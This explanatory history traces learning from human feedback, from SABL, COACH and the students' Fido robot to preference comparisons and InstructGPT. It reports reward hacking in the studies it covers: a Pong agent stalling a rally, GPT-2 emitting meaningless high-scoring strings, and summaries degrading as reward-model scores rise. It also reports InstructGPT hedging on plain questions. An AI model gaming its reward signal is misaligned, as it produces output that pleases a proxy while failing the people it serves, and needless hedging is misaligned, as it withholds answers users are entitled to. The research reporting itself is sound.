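A trainer's strategy changes what silence means, but not what praise or punishment means. A learner that assumes the wrong strategy can mistake silent approval for disapproval, or the reverse.

A second version, I-SABL, works out the strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions there. It then scores each action in every situation as

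α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

where β is positive if silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests disapproval. For the reward-focused trainer in the table, one silence would count against an action about 60 per cent as heavily as a punishment.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions with students and amateur dog trainers, who taught a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog could run in four directions. The first study compared SABL with two learners that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1. One ignored silence, as TAMER originally did, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the right response to rats at all twelve points in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the others.

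This version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, for whom silence means nothing, so its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit signals. For example, it used only the trainer's last signal about each run, which let people correct a mistake, while the other learners added up all the signals. The study did not measure how much this mattered.

The second study is better evidence that learning from silence helps. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL. More of these participants had experience of training dogs, and such people tended to reward good behaviour and ignore mistakes, leaving silences that SABL did not use.

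Simulated trainers showed how many signals a learner can save. The learner had to identify one of 192 possible tasks in a grid of 225 squares, taught by a punishment-focused trainer:

| Learner | Steps needed | Explicit signals needed |
|---|---|---|
| SABL, told the right strategy | 51 | 11 |
| I-SABL | 76 | 15 |
| SABL, assuming a balanced trainer | 191 | 37 |
| SABL, assuming a reward-focused trainer | Failed in most runs | – |

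As the learner improves, this trainer punishes it less often and so gives less feedback, but a learner that treats silence as a sign it acted correctly continues to learn from it.

How useful this is with human trainers depends on who they are. The researchers recruited trainers for the two user studies from dog-training forums, and these trainers were reward-focused in 125 sessions, balanced in 93, punishment-focused in six and mostly silent in three. In a third study, Loftin and colleagues used paid online workers, who followed a balanced strategy in about 86 per cent of the sessions analysed and a reward-focused one in 11 per cent. It made little difference whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

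Trainers can also change strategy partway through a session. In the first study, ten of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused ended as balanced. I-SABL estimates a single strategy from the whole session so far, so its estimate would be slow to reflect such a change.

### COACH and praise for improvement

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL assume that people judge an action the same way throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by having people train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told participants that the dog started out bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

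Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, they praised the first step of the third round if it was an improvement and criticized the same step otherwise. Its average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage* of an action:

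A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that state. Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner takes its usual route 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent.

| Route taken | Advantage if it usually crosses green | Advantage if it usually takes the long way | Advantage if it usually takes the short way |
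|---|---|---|---|
| Across green (0) | −0.75 | −5 | −9.25 |
| Long way round (5) | +4.25 | 0 | −4.25 |
| Short safe route (10) | +9.25 | +5 | +0.75 |

The middle row changes from praise to punishment as the learner improves. In the bottom row, praise for the best route fades as that route becomes a habit. Animal trainers who shape behaviour in steps give feedback in much the same way, and the people in the experiment roughly followed this pattern too. But for a dog that had always taken the long way, the formula predicts no feedback, while participants gave it the harshest average rating. They apparently compared its behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

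Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), stores no prediction of the trainer's reward. Each signal directly changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The feedback is f, the learning rate is α, and π(s, a) is the probability of the action just taken. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in this direction, and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the learner trying some actions less often than others. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy settles at a point where no small change would improve it.

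One of the researchers tested COACH on a physical robot by training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a games controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The +1 and −1 buttons mainly affected the robot's actions in roughly the half-second before the trainer could react. The +4 button used an eligibility trace that took almost four minutes to fade by half, so it could reinforce nearly everything in a training session.

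The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. It learned to follow a pink ball, to hide from it, to approach it from far away but retreat when close, and to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The fifth behaviour was going to the cylinder. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

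TAMER learned only the three behaviours that did not have to be built from simpler ones, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used many quick presses to teach it to stay still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after a single press of praise.

Under TAMER's update rule, praise can weaken the action it follows if the reward is smaller than predicted. Suppose TAMER predicts a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for moving. If the agent stays and the trainer presses once for praise, giving a reward of 1, then at a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for staying drops to 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3, and moving now has the higher predicted reward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise strengthens the action.

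The TurtleBot tests show that COACH can work quickly with an expert trainer, but they are a weak comparison of COACH and TAMER. The only trainer had helped design COACH and used the training strategies it was built for. TAMER also had no equivalent of the long-lasting +4 signal, which the trainer relied on when using the ball as a lure.

### Reward as communication

People might use praise as an incentive, expecting the learner to seek as much of it as possible, or as a message, expecting the learner to work out what they want. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues distinguished between the two by looking for positive reward cycles, which are loops that trap a learner only if it tries to accumulate praise.

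Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering a garden. In the first experiment, they judged single steps by 24 different dogs, using a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that would let a dog gain net reward by walking in a loop. To avoid guessing how many praises make up for a shock, the researchers asked participants which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would prefer to nothing, and used the answers to count such loops through the garden. The result was similar when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

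In another experiment, a single dog improved according to a fixed script. People praised its correct steps less over time but did not stop. After seven in-game days of perfect performance, they still gave the steps along the path an average reward of 0.43, on a scale where praise was worth 0.5 and a treat 1.

The strongest test used simulated dogs that learned from participants' feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained either a learner that treated feedback as evidence of the wanted behaviour or one that tried to maximise its reward. People could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising learners often walked back and forth collecting praise and never entered the house. Participants did not reduce their praise for steps along the path in response. In all three versions, learners that planned ahead were harder to teach than those that learned by habit,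 because they were better at finding these loops. Results were much the same when the learner was shown as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

These findings are evidence against treating human reward as a quantity to add up, and they broadly support policy shaping and SABL, which treat it as a judgment of whether an action was right. But only 15 of the 39 people in the first experiment clearly praised right actions and punished wrong ones. Another 16 judged the square the dog stepped onto, and praised the dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

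For policy shaping, that second habit is worse than random error. After two such praises, a learner that assumed the trainer was right 80 per cent of the time would be 94 per cent sure that the dog should walk away from the house. SABL also assumes that mistakes are random, and knowing when the trainer stays silent does not correct that assumption. The learner would need to allow for the possibility that the trainer is judging places instead of actions.

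The evidence for COACH is mixed. The advantage formula predicts that praise will fade, as it did, but it also predicts that praise for a fully learned action will almost vanish, and after seven perfect days it had not. COACH strengthens whatever earns praise, so praise for walking the wrong way along the path would mislead it too. Ho and colleagues did not test COACH.

People also seem to treat feedback as a message when they receive it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues caution that incentive and message can overlap, since praise probably signals that an action was right partly by being pleasant to receive. In a task with only one choice, praise used as an incentive looks the same as praise used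 as a message.

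## Fido, a trainable robot built by two high-school students, 2016

Around 2015 Joshua Gruenstein and Michael Truell, students at the Horace Mann school in the Bronx, set out to build a robot dog. Neither knew much about machine learning, so they read and experimented, and their idea became more general. By 2016 they had Fido, a control program that could run on different robots and learn tasks from a person's rewards and punishments. Gruenstein did more of the hardware and Truell did more of the software. Truell is now chief executive of the AI coding company Cursor (Lake, 2026, *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*).

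The students wanted anybody to be able to teach a robot a new task, without an expert writing code for it. They thought reinforcement learning suited this aim, but that a standard method such as Q-learning needed thousands of rewards to learn even a basic task. A person will not give that many, so the rewards have to come from another machine that can keep giving them indefinitely and without mistakes.

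A robot that learns with a table of values can need thousands of reward signals. Suppose it has two motors with 11 speeds each, which makes 121 possible actions, and its sensors distinguish ten situations. The table then has 1,210 entries, one for each action in each situation. Trying each entry once, at one signal every two seconds, would take about 40 minutes, and the trainer would spend most of that time judging actions that look almost identical.

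Policy shaping, SABL and COACH all changed how a learner interprets a trainer's signal. Fido instead treats each signal as an ordinary Q-learning reward and tries to learn more from it.

### Estimating the value of untried actions

The central part of Fido is a technique called wire fitting, which Baird and Klopf (1993), in *Reinforcement Learning with High-Dimensional, Continuous Actions*, developed at a US Air Force laboratory. For each state, the program produces a few points, and each point is an action with an estimated value. As the state changes, the points move and trace out curves, which Baird and Klopf called wires. A formula then estimates the value of any other action u from the wires:

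Q(u) = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / [(u − uᵢ)² + c(q_max − qᵢ)]

Here uᵢ is the action of wire i, qᵢ is its value, q_max is the highest value of any wire, and c is a small number that controls smoothing. The result is a weighted average in which a wire gets more weight the closer its action is to u and the closer its value is to q_max.

Suppose a robot has a line to its left and can steer anywhere from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). Its program has three wires and uses c = 0.1. The table shows how much each wire contributes to the estimate for steering at −0.7, which the robot has never tried.

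| Wire | Steering | Value | Squared distance from −0.7 | 0.1 × gap to the highest value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | −1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 6.67 |
| Slight left | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0 | 11.11 |
| Right | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.69 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The estimate is (6.67 × 0.2 + 11.11 × 0.8 − 0.55 × 0.5) / 18.33, or 0.54. Hard left and slight left are equally far from −0.7, but slight left counts for more because its value is higher. Weighting by distance alone would give an estimate of 0.47.

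The formula also makes the best action easy to find, because it is always one of the wires. At a steering angle of exactly −0.4, the slight-left wire's denominator is zero, which gives it unlimited weight, so the estimate there is 0.8. Everywhere else the estimate is an average of numbers no higher than 0.8, so it cannot exceed 0.8. The program only has to compare three values, whereas most other ways of representing a curve would require it to search for the peak before every move. The curve need not pass through the lower wires. For example, the estimate at 0.6 is −0.33 instead of −0.5, because the two better wires raise the average.

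Suppose the robot steers at −0.7 and the trainer gives a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0, the corrected value is 0.54 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.54) = −0.23. The program shifts the wires until the curve passes close to that value at −0.7, then trains a neural network to output the shifted wires when it receives similar sensor readings. This one reward changes the estimates for a range of steering angles, both in the current state and in similar ones.

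This generalisation lowers the value of a good action. The slight-left wire carries 61 per cent of the weight at −0.7, so it takes much of the correction when the robot overdoes the turn. Later rewards have to separate the slight turn from the excessive one, as they had to separate holes from cleared rows in the Tetris example.

### An earlier robot with the same wires

The combination of wires and a neural network predates Fido, and the Fido software library's documentation credits it to Chris Gaskett and colleagues at the Australian National University. *Q-Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Gaskett, Wettergreen and Zelinsky, 1999) tested it in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for a Vision Based Mobile Robot* (Gaskett, Fletcher and Zelinsky) then used it on a real wheeled robot with a camera.

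The robot learned to wander around an office without hitting anything. A program rewarded it for keeping carpet in view, moving forward and moving smoothly. One trial lasted 25 minutes and 15,637 actions, and ended when the robot clipped a pillar that neither its camera nor its infrared sensors had detected. The robot also learned to approach an object, which it did adequately after 15 minutes, or about 1,500 camera frames. A person giving one reward every two seconds would need almost nine hours to give 15,637 rewards and 50 minutes to give 1,500.

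These totals overstate how much information the robot needed. During the wandering trial it acted about ten times a second, so many consecutive rewards must have carried nearly the same information. Gaskett and colleagues describe another difficulty that short steps create for Q-learning. One bad action lasting a tenth of a second hardly affects the reward the robot can get afterwards, so the values of good and bad actions are almost equal, and errors in the network can hide the difference. To address this, they used a variant called advantage learning, which magnifies the differences between the actions' values.

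### Learning more from each reward

Fido adds an exploration rule designed to waste few of the trainer's signals. The library can choose actions with a *softmax*, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/T). Q is the action's estimated value, and T is an exploration constant, commonly between 0.01 and 1. If the robot chose only among the three wires in the table, at T = 1 it would pick slight left 55 per cent of the time, hard left 30 per cent and right 15 per cent. At T = 0.1, it would pick slight left more than 99 per cent of the time.

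Fido explores more when its estimates are less certain. An untrained robot tries many different actions, so the trainer has an early chance to see a good one. As the estimates become more certain, the robot experiments less, and the trainer no longer has to scold it for trying things that have already failed. A fixed exploration constant would produce either too little exploration early in training or too much later.

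Fido also stores recent experiences and trains on them repeatedly, a technique called *replay*. In a table with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0, one reward of −1 moves an entry from 0 to −0.5. Training on the same reward four more times takes it to −0.97. Without replay, the trainer would have to punish the same action in the same state five times to reach the same value.

Gaskett and colleagues had already used replay. It suits a human trainer particularly well because people need a second or two to judge an action, and the computer can use that time to replay stored experiences. Keeping only recent experiences also helps when the trainer's standard changes, because the computer eventually discards praise given under the old standard.

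The last addition is automatic resizing of the neural network. For a robot with two motors, each wire consists of two motor speeds and a value, so a network that produces four wires has 12 outputs. With five sensor inputs and ten hidden neurons, this network has 192 adjustable numbers. Many different settings of these numbers would fit fifteen rewards equally well, and some would give absurd results in situations the robot has not met. Halving the hidden neurons leaves 102 adjustable numbers, but a network that is too small cannot represent a complicated task.

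Programmers usually choose the size of a neural network by training several of different sizes and comparing them. This takes only computer time when the reward is coded, but a human trainer may have to teach the robot again for each size, so it helps if the program adjusts the number of neurons itself.

### Three robots and a phone

The students wrote more than 5,000 lines of C++ without relying on other machine-learning software, tested the program on a simulated robot, and built three real ones:

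| Robot | Body | How it moves | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing One | 3D-printed chassis | Two wheels with separate motors | Intel Edison |
| Thing Two | Stacked polycarbonate plates | A "kiwi drive", whose three wheels can carry it in any direction without turning | Raspberry Pi Zero, costing $5 |
| Thing Three | Curved, 3D-printed arm | Three motorised joints | Raspberry Pi Zero |

The same code ran on all three robots. This is a good test of a general controller, because a command that drives one robot forward won't work on another. On the kiwi drive, for instance, the program had to learn how the three wheel speeds combine to move the robot.

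Fido's trainer used a phone app to send rewards from −1 to 1. A graded reward can carry more information than a button press for "good" or "bad", which carries at most one bit. If the app distinguished steps of 0.1, there would be 21 possible rewards, and each one sent could carry up to 4.4 bits. In practice trainers would convey less than that, because nobody uses all 21 levels equally often and without error.

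The students counted the rewards Fido needed to learn each task. Their paper gives these results:

| Task | Fido | Q-learning with discrete actions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving tasks in simulation (medians) | 10 to 16 | 42 to 69 |
| Following a line, real robot | 15 | – |
| Driving to a point, real robot | 18 | – |
| Relearning with a motor unplugged, real robot | 6 | – |

The unplugged motor is the most interesting case for teaching by reward. A programmer would have had to foresee the fault or rewrite the driving code, but the person with the phone only had to keep judging what the robot did and did not need to know which motor had failed.

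In *Fido*, their abstract for the Intel International Science and Engineering Fair, Truell and Gruenstein report that the system learned every task they gave it, in simulation and on hardware. They won a second award of $2,000 at the fair and another second award from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

### What "four times faster" measured

*Fido*, Gruenstein and Truell's online summary of the project, describes a system that learns from humans "four times faster than the current industry standard". The figure matches the simulated driving tasks, where the two ends of the ranges give ratios of 4.2 and 4.3. But in those tests software gave the rewards, promptly and by a fixed rule. The tests show that Fido needed fewer of these rewards than discrete Q-learning did, but not how large its advantage would be if a person gave late, careless or inconsistent feedback.

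The hardware results are better evidence about human reward. The real robots needed 15 and 18 signals, close to the 10 to 16 in simulation, so human trainers do not seem to have slowed Fido down much on simple tasks. But there is no matching result for discrete Q-learning taught by a person, so a fourfold gain has not been shown for human training.

Discrete Q-learning was also an easy method to beat. Wire fitting was more than twenty years old by then, and TAMER, which learns from human trainers, dated from 2009. Fido differs from discrete Q-learning in its wires, exploration rule, replay and resizing, so the comparison cannot show which of them reduced the number of reward signals needed. Testing the design of Gaskett and colleagues on the same tasks would have isolated the effect of the students' own additions, and a test against TAMER would have shown whether Fido was an advance for people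 who want to train a robot.

The comparison also weakens the students' diagnosis that discrete Q-learning needs thousands of rewards. In their simulator its median was never above 69, which a person giving one signal every two seconds could supply in under two and a half minutes. Fido would take about half a minute, which is more pleasant, but a person could train either method on these tasks. The diagnosis holds for larger problems, where a table has thousands of entries to fill. An approach like Fido's should have a bigger advantage there, though the driving tasks were too small to test that.

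One of the simulated tasks, labeled "noisy", included an extra sensor input that varied at random, so the task tested whether the network could learn to ignore a useless sensor. Robots do face this problem, but it differs from noisy feedback because every reward in the task was still correct. An irrelevant input makes it harder for a robot to tell which situation a reward belongs to, whereas a wrong reward teaches it the wrong thing even when it has identified the situation correctly.

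Replay could make Fido more vulnerable to such mistakes. If a trainer sends −1 by accident, five rounds of training on it push the table entry in the earlier example to −0.97, just as they would for a deserved punishment. The mistake continues to affect training until it leaves the store or later rewards outweigh it. A simulator test that reversed one reward in ten would have been easy to run and would have shown how serious this problem is.

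Late rewards could cause similar trouble. Like Cobot, the library's update function applies each reward to the robot's last action. Unless the robot acts slowly enough for the trainer to keep up, late praise goes to the wrong action, and replay then repeats the error.

Fido's library also lets the user choose any discount factor from 0 to 1, whereas TAMER ignores future reward. Someone who trained Fido with a high discount factor and a lot of praise would risk the robot getting stuck in loops, as Knox and Stone's simulated cars did.

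The students ran 25 trials of each hardware task but did not report how many people gave the rewards. If the two inventors gave all of them, the trials show how much results vary from one attempt to the next with an expert teaching, but not what to expect from newcomers, whose results varied widely when they trained TAMER.

The paper's two tables also disagree because of an error. One gives 6 rewards for a simulated task called "Flash" and the other gives 3. This does not affect the driving tasks behind the fourfold claim. But a difference of three rewards is large when the totals are this small, so the smaller numbers are best read as approximate.

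### Cheap hardware and human patience

Despite these reservations, the project showed that a robot can learn from a person without a powerful computer. The example network, with 192 adjustable numbers, needs only about 200 multiplications to produce its wires, and comparing their values gives the best action. The rest of the work is training, and Gaskett and colleagues point out that this can wait until the processor is free. The students noticed practically no delay on the $5 Raspberry Pi Zero.

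They also reduced the number of rewards needed to what an ordinary person might give. Most people who trained Cobot gave it 20 signals or fewer, so a learner that needed hundreds would have learned almost nothing from any one of them. Fido's hardware tasks took between 6 and 18 signals, few enough for a trainer to see progress before getting bored.

The students said they could train Fido to follow a line faster than they could program it to. This is easy to believe if we exclude the time they spent writing Fido, since giving fifteen reward signals takes half a minute at the usual rate. Excluding that time is reasonable for someone who downloads the finished software and wants to teach a robot several tasks.

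Such a user would still make some technical decisions. The library's documentation lists twelve settings for the learner underneath Fido, including the number of wires, the range of allowed actions and the discount factor, and advises using more wires for more complex tasks. Somebody must also choose the sensors, because a trainer's praise cannot supply a missing measurement. Gaskett and colleagues found that their robot could not learn to wander until they added its own speed to its inputs. Before that, the effect of a single command was too small to distinguish from noise.

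The low counts also depend on simple sensing. A line sensor gives only a few numbers, and nearby readings usually call for similar steering, which suits a learner that interpolates. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. Gaskett and colleagues reduced their images to a grid of 35 carpet measurements before learning began, and their robot still acted thousands of times in a single trial. Fido's results are therefore weak evidence of how many signals a robot would need to learn from raw images.

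Truell wrote most of the public version of Fido, and Gruenstein helped with the simulator. The library's description still labels it a beta, and the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms records the last change to the code in January 2020. On a personal website, Gruenstein traces an interest in robots that learn from human feedback to high school. Gruenstein later founded a robotics company, Tutor Intelligence. According to Demaitre (2026), in *Tutor Intelligence builds Data Factory to train robot AI*, the company's human tutors use a scoring method similar to the one Gruenstein developed as a student.

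## From single rewards to comparisons, and from robots to language models, 2017 to 2023

Fido's robots learned from only a few sensor readings, and learning from a screen full of pixels was much harder. By 2017, deep neural networks could learn to play Atari video games from the screen image, but they needed a coded score and the equivalent of weeks of continuous play, far more than a person could judge.

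In 2017, two groups tried to bring human feedback to problems of this size. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, then used their choices to train a reward model that scored the rest of the program's behavior. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues kept the live button presses and reduced what the program had to learn from them. OpenAI then applied the comparison method to text.

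### Choosing the better of two clips

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, ran three processes at the same time:

1. A policy acts in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell".
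3. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices, and the policy trains on its updated predictions.

The reward model gives a number to every step of behaviour. To predict a choice, the program adds up these numbers over each clip, which gives two totals, R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Only the difference between the totals matters. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

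Suppose the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. Then P = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73 per cent. If the person chooses the first clip, training raises the predicted reward of every step in it and lowers that of every step in the second. This correction is proportional to 0.27, the predicted probability of the other choice. If the person chooses the second clip, training makes the opposite correction, which is 2.7 times as large.

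People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. If the totals differ by 10, the formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at about one in 22,000, so a single slip would change the model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, and a slip in an obvious case has almost no effect.

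Comparisons remove several kinds of feedback noise. The person's reaction delay no longer matters, because they are judging a recording. Silence isn't ambiguous, because "tie" and "can't tell" are separate answers. If the person's standard rises during training, the higher standard applies to both clips. Credit assignment is still a problem within each clip, since every step in the chosen clip gets the same correction.

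Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of reward. Adding 1 to the predicted reward of every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it could make a robot prolong a task it should finish. The researchers avoided this by removing early endings from their tasks and shifting the predictions to average zero.

### The backflip and the Atari games

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because it was unclear how to code a reward for it. They made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the experiment shows what expert trainers could do. They also taught a simulated two-legged robot to run on one leg with 800 comparisons.

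The researchers tested the program on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had coded rewards. They hid these rewards from the program and used them only to measure its performance. Contractors made most of the comparisons, following short instructions such as to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right.

On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons produced nearly the same performance as training on the coded reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained program beat the same kind of learner trained on the game's score, because the contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car as well as passing it. In Q*bert it never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers ran each human-trained program only once,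 so luck may explain some of these differences.

People compared clips from only a small fraction of the play, and the reward model scored the rest. Each Atari program trained for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of play at 15 steps a second. The contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each 25 steps long, which covered at most 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the total. At the US minimum wage, five hours of comparisons cost about $36, while the computing cost about $25.

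A policy trained against a reward model will also exploit the model's mistakes. In one test, the researchers collected every comparison at the beginning, when the program still played badly. Because the reward model had captured only part of the goal, the resulting Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The remedy was to keep asking for comparisons of *on-policy data*, meaning behaviour produced by the current version of the policy.

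### Deep TAMER

Warnell and colleagues extended TAMER, which learns to predict a trainer's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction, to the Atari game Bowling. The program received the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. The researchers first trained a neural network, without human feedback, to compress such images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct them. They then needed the trainer's feedback only to teach a small second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which action to take given those 100 numbers.

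Two other changes helped. The program stored every signal and trained on it repeatedly, as Fido did. It also spread the credit for each signal over roughly the previous four seconds, except the last fraction of a second. Trainers usually waited to see how many pins fell, which happened two to four seconds after the decisive throw or spin. When the researchers gave more of the credit to more recent actions, the program learned less well.

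Nine people each played two games, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a new program for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. On average, the programs passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and six of the nine programs finished ahead of their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the pixels. Two standard learners that used the game's score did not learn a successful policy even with 50 to 100 million steps of play.

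Bowling suits live feedback unusually well. It has four actions, and the result of each throw appears within seconds. The game's own score arrives too rarely to guide a learner that starts from scratch. The experiment shows that single rewards can work with images, but it does not show how Deep TAMER would do in a game that needs longer planning. Nobody in either project tested both methods on the same task.

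The methods also differ in how practical they are for a physical robot. Warnell and colleagues point out that the comparison method needs a simulator that runs about 10 million steps in the background while the person answers. Deep TAMER learns in real time on an ordinary laptop. With text, the comparison method's need for so much practice is easy to meet, because a computer can generate as many practice answers as needed without wearing out a robot's motors.

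### From clips to passages of text

A *language model* is a program that predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the comparison method to GPT-2, an OpenAI model that had already learned to write from a large collection of web pages.

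In the first two tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and contractors chose the happiest of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Labellers preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 10,000 or 20,000 choices gave similar results.

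The researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to a piece of text and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, the reward becomes

reward = reward model's score − β ln(π / ρ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the probability of some text from one in a million to one in a thousand. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69, so the change only pays if the reward model scores this text high enough to make up for it.

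In a test without the penalty, where a program replaced the labellers, the model produced strings like "easily easily easily", which scored well but meant nothing. The penalty keeps the text readable and close to the kind of text the reward model has learned to judge. The simulated robots had no such penalty because they started with random movements, which were not worth staying close to.

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels, and the models trained on them mostly copied whole sentences from the source, skipping irrelevant openings. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the models' summaries. The researchers concluded that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to check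 a summary's accuracy.

More labels would not have corrected this, because the labellers all used the same shortcut. The labels were also noisy. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The labellers agreed with one another, and with the researchers, only 38 to 46 per cent of the time.

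### Better summaries, then InstructGPT

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the same group at OpenAI paid more attention to the people giving the feedback. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work throughout. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time when choosing between two summaries, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

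Researchers collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train a model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In a comparison of larger models, about a third of the gap between the two methods arose because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries.

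Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a policy trains too hard against a reward model. They trained a series of policies with progressively weaker drift penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. Quality rose at first and then fell, although the reward model predicted it would keep rising. With the weakest penalties, people liked summaries less when their predicted scores were higher. The drift penalty therefore limits reward hacking only at the right strength, and finding that strength takes fresh human judgements.

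InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

1. Labellers wrote good answers, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
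3. The model from the first stage trained on the reward model's scores for about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels and a penalty for drifting from where it had started.

A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. A complete ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent two-way choices could carry.

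Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. Part of this gain came from the first stage of training, in which the model imitated written answers. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a model that had completed only that stage about 73 per cent of the time, which is a better measure of what the rankings added. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

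The feedback also had side effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a plain answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility. The third stage made the model worse at some standard language tests, though mixing in more of GPT-3's original training greatly reduced this loss.

### Robot and language-model training compared

The table compares a person training a robot live, as with Nexi and Fido, with the simulated robots of 2017 and with InstructGPT.

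| | Live robot training | Simulated robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually one trainer | Contractors or the researchers | About 40 contractors |
| What they judge | What the robot has just done | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four to nine whole answers to a prompt |
| When | While the robot acts | From recordings, as training continues | Mostly before the reinforcement learning begins |
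| How often | Every few seconds; 6 to 18 rewards per task for Fido | 700 to 900 comparisons for most tasks | One ranking for each of 33,000 prompts |
| What the learner already knows | Little beyond what the designers built in | Nothing about the task | How to write fluent text on most subjects |

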